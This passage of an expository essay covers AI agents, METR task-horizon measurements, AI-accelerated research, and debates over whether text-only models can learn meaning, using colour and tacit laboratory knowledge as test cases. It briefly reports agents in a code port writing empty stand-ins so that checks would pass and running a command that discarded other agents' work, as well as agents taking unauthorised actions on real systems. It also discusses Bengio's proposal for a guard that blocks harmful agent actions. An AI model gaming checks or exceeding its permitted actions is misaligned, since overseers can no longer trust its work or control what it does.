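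Auto-GPT made that weakness famous. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it in March 2023 as a harness for OpenAI's GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted the model to divide it into smaller tasks and carry them out. Many users found that it repeated searches, lost track of what it had done and ran up charges without finishing. The usual version of GPT-4 accepted only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the program had to remove older results from the prompt and might not retrieve the right ones later. The model also judged its own progress, often without a test to show whether it was right.

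Small errors compound over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes 50 steps in a row only 0.5 per cent of the time. If a perfect checker examines each step and the agent has up to three independent attempts, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole chain 95 per cent. Real checkers are not perfect and repeated attempts tend to fail in similar ways, but the difference shows why the same kind of loop could stall in 2023 and translate Bun in 2026. By then, Sumner had a compiler and 60,000 tests to check the work, as well as a far better model.

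### Where the agency comes from

Some researchers trace a model's ability to pursue goals to the people who wrote its training text. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that a model predicts text better if it infers what the author believes and wants. For example, an engineer who has written "the server crashed again" will probably check the error log next, and a model that has inferred the engineer's goal can predict this. Andreas claims only that models form partial and unreliable representations of an author's beliefs and desires.

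In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes the model from the characters it produces, and compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws have no goal, but animals that seek goals can exist under them. Similarly, a model with no goal of its own can produce a character who has one. Changing the prompt can change the character, for example from a determined engineer to a lazy one.

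A second source of agency is the loop, which carries out the step the model writes and shows it the result. Without the loop, the engineer's next step is only text. ReAct is good evidence that imitation and a loop together produce some agency, because PaLM had learned only by predicting text. But ReAct's household tasks were short, and Auto-GPT's users found that this kind of agency soon failed on longer ones.

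Reinforcement learning on long tasks is the third. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the companion site to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training strengthens whatever works, including the pursuit of goals. Difficult tasks require persistence and finding ways around obstacles, so training a system to succeed at them strengthens both. In their view, the system will then behave as though it wants things, even if it never imitates someone who does. Practice could also teach persistence that rarely appears in writing, since people seldom record every command they tried during a week of debugging.

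The Bun port doesn't let us separate the effects of the three, because Fable 5 had all of them. The agents may have written the empty stand-ins because they were imitating programmers in a hurry, or because training that rewards passing a check encouraged it. The loop accounts for little of the recent progress. METR tested both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 inside a loop, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks about 200 times as long. A developer could measure how much of the progress came from practice by testing a model in the same harness before and after its reinforcement learning on long tasks.

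### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

If acting is optional, developers could avoid its dangers by building tools that only give advice. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools for two reasons. A tool that waits for a person to approve every step is slower and more expensive. An agent is also better at learning and solving problems, because it can choose what data to examine, calculations to make and experiments to run.

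In the Bun port, the agents saved changes faster than a person could have approved them. They saved 6,502 in all, and if Sumner had spent five minutes approving each one, it would have taken him 542 hours, or 68 eight-hour days. They saved 695 changes in the busiest hour, about one every five seconds. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that six months earlier, most proposed changes to Bun had come from people prompting Claude, but now they came from "Claude prompting Claude".

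The argument is weaker when results take a long time to check. A trial of fish oil takes months whether or not a doctor spends an hour approving the design, so removing the doctor saves almost no time. Even with Bun, Sumner kept the few decisions that were hard to reverse. The pressure Gwern describes therefore applies most to work with many small steps that can be tested quickly.

His point about learning is also partly about speed. An adviser could have asked a person to run the compiler and report the errors, and would have received the same information as the agents did, but no one would have had the patience to do this for 16,000 errors.

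### Bengio's Scientist AI

An AI system can act autonomously without serving its user's purpose. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real systems, including the hacking incidents mentioned in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues had already proposed building powerful AI that does not act at all. They called this design Scientist AI and described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

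It has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Instead of settling on one theory, the system weighs each theory *T* by its probability given the data *D*:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T)$$

Here *x* is the question and *y* is a possible answer. The system treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, not as something to repeat or believe. For example, it should explain why medical writers recommended bleeding patients, and separately estimate the probability that bleeding works. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't separate why people wrote something from whether it is true.

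Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to help human scientists and to guard against harmful actions by agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. In the Bun port, a guard could have stopped the command that discarded unsaved work, provided it had the information that other agents shared the folder. The empty stand-ins would have been harder to catch, since they harmed no one and were wrong only because Sumner wanted functions that worked. A guard would need information about what he wanted, and critics say text often leaves out that kind of context.

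Such a system can also be turned into an agent. Someone could ask it which command is most likely to make all of Bun's tests pass, run the command, add the result to the next question and ask again. This is the agent loop, and the predictor needs no goals of its own for it to work. A design that only predicts can remove the unwanted goals that come from training, but it cannot stop people from putting the predictor in a loop. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on controlling who can do that, and many people will want to if Gwern is right about the savings.

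### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR measures autonomy by the length of tasks, using the time a skilled person needs for each one. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

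| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is for 50 per cent success. The length falls to 70 minutes for 80 per cent success and about 18 minutes for 90 per cent, so someone who hands over a day's work can't count on getting it back finished. GPT-4's 50 per cent horizon was 3.5 minutes. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and METR considered its tasks too short to give a reliable figure beyond that.

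The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before any other uncertainty is included.

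Increasing task length by the same factor also does not represent the same amount of progress each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. How much the models are improving can therefore change while the line on METR's chart stays straight.

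METR's newest study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

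The writer Ramez Naam thinks the measurements mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there manage much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on the trend predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

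The rewriting of Bun is consistent with the measured horizons. The agents did three years' worth of an engineer's work, but no agent did it as one task. Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, or roughly four hours for each of the 1,448 files. That is well within the horizons, and the workflows divided the job into still smaller pieces. Sumner supplied the long-range plan. If a single agent had needed to plan and carry out the whole rewrite, it would have been a task of several years.

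### How much AI research AI does

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which includes both writing code that a test can check and choosing what to study. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic also reported that it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling that pace, especially if the work it led was easier than the rest.

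Newer evidence suggests the pace is close to that doubling. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR's wider range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the pace may not have doubled.

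Earlier estimates were lower. Six weeks before, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. A later document, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's number is higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models.

In informal polls, employees gave a much higher estimate: the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. If half of its work went 12 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. The slow half might include waiting for a model to train or deciding which result to believe.

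METR found that the agents mostly served as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

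Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain in research ability. METR notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could soon be too low if agents take over more of the research.

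## What text teaches about colour

The agents that translated Bun worked only with text, in the form of instructions, code and error messages. Most human writing is about things that aren't text, such as bears, ropes and colours, and some critics argue that a system can't learn what these words mean just by reading. Colour is a good test of this objection because people perceive it only by sight. People born blind and models trained only on text have both had to learn about colour without seeing it.

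### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the objection its best-known form in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would find each word defined by more words they didn't know, and would never reach the things the words refer to.

Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes. A system would first use its senses to tell things apart and sort them into categories. The names of those categories would be its basic words, and it could build the rest of the language by combining them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra looks like. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls the link through the senses "direct grounding" and the link through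 description "indirect grounding".

According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and not neural networks. Others have since extended his argument to text in general, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply it to language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

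The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that, although it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help. The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
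2. A language model learns only from form, such as marks on a page or characters in a file.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for anyone to learn the relation.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. The first premise is therefore a definition, and the second is true of any model trained only on text, so the argument depends on the third. They hold the third premise as a matter of principle, so in their view no number of intercepted messages would be enough.

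Bender and Koller also predict that people will eventually notice when a system hasn't learned meaning. People always have new things to say, so the system would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that a system must either understand language or memorise replies, and the experiments on memory show that models also learn general patterns. In 2019 Bender and Koller told GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about the bear and the sticks, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They learned from far more text than the octopus, which had read only two people's messages.

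Code raises a difficulty for the third premise. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java programs could not run one, because it would never have observed what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes tests that state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This makes the third premise partly empirical, since whether it holds depends on what the text contains.

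### What people born blind know

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" described their texture.

In *How the Blind “See” Colour*, Saysani (2017) asked people born blind to judge how similar named colours were. A statistical method turned their judgements into a map, placing colours further apart the more different people thought they were. The map resembled Isaac Newton's colour circle, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. People who had lost their sight later in life produced a similar map. Some earlier studies using this method found that people born blind had only a limited grasp of the order of colours.

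In another of Saysani's experiments, people with severe red-green colour blindness compared coloured cards, and the difference between red and green almost disappeared from their map. It reappeared when the cards had the colour names printed on them, so the words let people make a distinction they could not see.

Knowing how colours relate to each other does not tell someone the colour of a particular thing. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers correlated the results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relationship. They also scored how concisely and consistently the sighted participants described their piles, with higher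 scores for features that are easier to put into words.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average blind person compared with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Average sighted person compared with the other sighted people | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind group's sorting showed no such colour groups. Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour.

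Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A person who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is pink. This method leads to mistakes about unusual animals. For example, half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur. But inference sometimes works better than looking. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55 per cent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said that they have skin instead.

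Ordinary conversation may contain too little information about animal colours, as Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, a reply to Kim and colleagues. People rarely mention what everyone can see, and they write about black sheep disproportionately often. A language model learns from the same lopsided descriptions.

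Animals may also be an unusually hard case. Kim and colleagues suggest that blind people might agree more with sighted people about the colours of common foods than about those of animals. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared animals with objects and found that the two groups shared much of their knowledge but differed most on animals.

Kim and other colleagues then studied what people understand about colour beyond such facts. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes three experiments in which 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people named the colours of objects, explained those colours, and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. According to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), blind people sometimes named a different colour but gave a sensible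 explanation, such as that a polar bear is black to absorb heat. The two groups also made similar judgements about imaginary objects. The blind participants had learned more from language about how colour works than about which animals are white.

These results refute Locke's claim, but not Harnad's. People born blind can feel warmth and texture, handle objects and ask questions. They have many directly grounded words that they can use to learn about colour indirectly, whereas a model trained only on text has no such words.

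### How colour similarities get into text

Such a model can still learn which colours resemble each other, because similar colours often belong to similar things and their names therefore appear near the same words. Suppose that we count how often three colour words appear near three other words in a sample of text:

| | fire | sunset | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| orange | 5 | 6 | 1 |
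| blue | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Treating each row as a list of numbers, *u* or *v*, we can measure the similarity of two rows by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The result is 0.98 for red and orange and 0.34 for red and blue. The counts are invented, but Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found the same kind of pattern in real text. They used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and a system of colour coordinates called CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. For the 18 most common colour words, they compared these distances with the similarity of the words inside three early language models.

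Google's BERT, one of the models, scored at most 0.26 when the words appeared in sentences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.26 means that the model and CIELAB would agree about 63 per cent of the time on questions such as whether red is closer to orange or to blue. Simple counts of neighbouring words reached at most 0.17. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the agreement was no longer statistically significant.

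The relationship is weak, but the models were small by current standards, and larger versions of BERT generally did better than smaller ones. More recent models have reproduced human judgements of colour similarity from text alone when asked to compare named colours.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Colour might be unusually easy to learn from text, since people have so many words for it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of 4,442 words with people's on 18 features. Seven were general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body.

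They tested two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and two trained on text and images, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each feature, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows how many features met this standard:

| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
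| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement was much lower for the senses and actions, as a grounding theorist would expect. But all six successes in those columns came from GPT-4, so the limits of the other three models were not limits of language models in general. All four models date from 2023.

A model may also give poor ratings because it uses the scale differently from people, even if it has the relevant knowledge. In other research, training a model on 2,000 human ratings greatly improved its estimates of the age when people learn words. A 2026 paper discusses this kind of training as an alternative to adding images. If the training also improved sensory ratings for words that weren't among the training examples, much of the knowledge that seemed missing was probably in the text already.

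Both people and models can have knowledge without using it. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Models show a similar gap. Their answers are closer to people's when researchers ask them to rate sensory features directly. When researchers instead measured how much models used such features without being asked to rate them, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people.

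### Why similarity may not be enough

Even a system that knew exactly how similar the colours are to each other might not be able to tell which colour each word refers to. If red, yellow, green and blue were spaced equally around a circle, moving every name one place round would make "red" refer to yellow and "yellow" to green, but the distances between the names would stay the same. The names can be rotated into four positions, including the original, and each has a mirror image, so eight ways of matching the names to the colours fit the distances equally well.

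Real colours are less symmetrical. Pure yellow looks much lighter than pure blue, for example, and text that mentions this would rule out some of the eight. A sighted person who knew enough of these relations might be able to match all the names to colours correctly, but a system that has only text has no colours to match them to.

The system needs very little outside help, though. If someone shows it a red object, only two of the eight arrangements remain, and a yellow object settles which is right. It can then work out green and blue, which is Harnad's indirect grounding. Abdou and colleagues similarly fitted a formula to convert the models' representations of words into CIELAB coordinates. They had to supply the coordinates of some samples first, but the formula then predicted the colours of new ones well.

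The written record contains some of this help. Web pages often specify colours as numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen produces, and orange is 255, 165, 0. A model that has read enough code can therefore write a program that displays a patch of actual orange. It cannot see whether the program worked, and it relies on the screen's designers having connected the numbers to light.

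### Can relations among concepts be enough?

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill challenged the octopus argument's first premise. They argued that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. "Unicorn" has a meaning even though unicorns don't exist. Someone can understand what a postage stamp is by knowing how it relates to letters, payment and the post office. On this view, a model has much of the meaning of "red" if it represents red as similar to orange, different from green, and typical of blood and ripe tomatoes.

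Bender and Koller had already rejected a similar defence. They accept that models represent similarities between words, but call this a weak reflection of meaning because it would not let the octopus build a coconut catapult. Harnad can also accept that we learn "unicorn" from a description, but he argues that the description must eventually lead to words, such as "horse" and "horn", that we can apply to things directly.

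Harnad's two versions of the Turing test help to separate these positions. T2 requires a machine to converse as well as a person, and T3 also requires it to do what a person can do with the things it talks about. Relations among concepts may be enough to pass T2, and the quality of current chatbots makes that more plausible than it was in 2020. Those relations are not enough to pass T3, because a model without a camera may know that ripe tomatoes are red but can't tell whether the tomato on the table is ripe.

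The reply from conceptual roles is therefore stronger for terms such as "prime number" or "inflation", which people also learn mostly through other words, than for "red", which sighted people apply by looking. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call what a model can learn from text "meaning".

### What images add

A model trained on captioned photographs can learn which colours the words match. Bender and Koller proposed a test in which a system is given a photograph and asked how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They argued that a system trained on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, could not answer. But they accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, so the success of current models trained that way does not contradict their argument.

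It is less clear whether training on images also improves a model's knowledge of things it is not currently being shown. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest for features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM 2. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on features associated with touch, perhaps because how a surface looks is a clue to how it feels.

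But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate the causes. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore account for much of the improvement. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, and compare their ratings.

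### Knowing about red and seeing red

None of these experiments tests whether a model experiences colour. Xu and colleagues first asked a model how strongly it experienced things through the senses and movement, and it replied that it had no body. They then asked how strongly human beings experience things in these ways, so the answers measure how well the model describes people's experiences.

Blind people's knowledge of colour also differs from the experience of seeing it. Young (2019), in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?*, reports that sighted people's brains represent "red" and "justice" in different regions, while blind people's brains represent both in a region for abstract concepts. In interviews for *Non-visual colour*, people who had never seen colours described them more abstractly than people who remembered them, but still associated them with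 objects and emotions, and had favourites.

Harnad distinguishes grounding from what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. A machine that sorts apples needs a camera and a way to tell red from green, but it can do the job whether or not it experiences either colour.

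## Laboratory skills that were not written down

People born blind can learn about colour from language because sighted people talk and write about it. But tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words, is missing from the written record. Without it, a laboratory scientist may follow a published description closely and still get no result.

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a well-documented case. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced this carbon dioxide laser, which it had first operated in secret two years earlier. It worked at full atmospheric pressure, which allowed a more powerful beam. No one else had managed to run a carbon dioxide laser at more than about half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

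In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how other laboratories learned to copy the laser. In the summer of 1971 he found two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

No one Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. The person who helped them had to have built one. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the specifications but had never made the laser work, and both failed.

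### What the papers left out

One missing detail was the length of a wire. The laser stored electric charge in a capacitor and released it through the gas in a pulse too short for an arc to form. Every wire has some inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, and a longer wire has more of it. In the simplest model, a capacitor *C* discharging through an inductance *L* reaches its peak current after a time:

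$$t=\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}$$

Four times the inductance therefore doubles the time. But a circuit diagram doesn't show how long a wire should be. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that scientists who worked from a diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. Those who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins and Thorne (2026) add in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that someone could copy the frame successfully without knowing why it mattered.

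Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to meet this standard and found it impossible. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins recalled in 2021 that the journals had contained very good information, but in 1974 he had described the early articles as little more than claims to have been first. Because many authors were not trying to explain everything,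 the failures are weak evidence about the limits of writing.

Collins did not rule out that a laboratory could succeed using only publications. He mentioned a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university was trying to follow it, but its scientists had begun by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes another case like the laser. Russian scientists measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat the measurements, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge required.

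### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his main example, that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. Software now recognises faces too. Its developers trained it on photographs and never found the rules that Polanyi thought people could not state. A machine can therefore acquire a skill that no one can describe.

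Language models pick up some skills of this kind from text. In *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it could not point to any particular feature that identified him. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a model can learn something from text that none of the writers stated.

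In 2010 Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which differ in how well a machine might acquire them. The first, which he calls relational, is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise it matters. The short wire is an example. Text could capture it, and the explanation is now in print, so a current model may well have learned it. A film of a working laser would also have shown the frame, though a viewer would have had no reason to notice it. An instrument could have measured the inductance, but only if someone had thought to check that wire. As Collins and Thorne point out, new research keeps producing knowledge of this kind, so the written record is always behind.

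Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. Polanyi's example was a pianist who falters when he starts to pay attention to his fingers. Written instructions help only a little with such a skill. Video shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press, though sensors on the keys could record that. Collins accepts that machines can reproduce somatic knowledge even if no one puts it into words.

The third kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a community and changes with it. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who rejected the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all decided not to pursue it. Among their reasons were that they had never heard of the journal or the author and that the same few people kept citing each other. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make these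 judgements mostly by talking in small groups of experts, which language models cannot join. Collins does not expect machines to acquire collective tacit knowledge in the foreseeable future.

A program could look up several of those reasons, including the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that no one could say where to set the threshold, and that a purely statistical filter would reject every radical new idea.

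But a model can also learn such judgements from examples. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a study in which scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from their own preprints. Invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists took part. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on those ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the leading models and agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers do. The ratings had therefore captured some of the community's unwritten taste. That taste is not always good, since the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings could learn this preference too.

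### A trial with 153 novices

If laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, a language model might be of little use to a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

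The researchers gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work without help from other people. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, one of which was cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing).

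| | Language model and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups in the first row differ by one person, and two more successes in the language-model group would have reversed their order. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

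Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no effect or even some harm, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. People with language models also tended to get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

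Tacit knowledge does not explain the pattern of failures very well. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which scientists usually learn from a mentor and which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. Language models also seemed to help most with this task. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences. The correct answers could have been written down, so these errors were not due to a lack of tacit knowledge.

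Demonstrations may have helped, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. But both groups could use YouTube, so the trial could not measure how much video contributed. The trial also did not test Collins's claim about personal contact, because neither group worked beside an experienced scientist, as the successful laser builders had. The internet-only group had plenty of written help too, so the trial measured what a language model adds to existing text and video, not how much written help contributes overall.

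How the participants used the models may have limited the benefit. In the language-model group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, so a model could not have seen what was wrong with their cells. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and every model used is now more than a year old. The results are a useful baseline for mid-2025, but they don't set an upper limit on how much current models can help a beginner, or how much any model can help an expert.

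### Robots in place of hands

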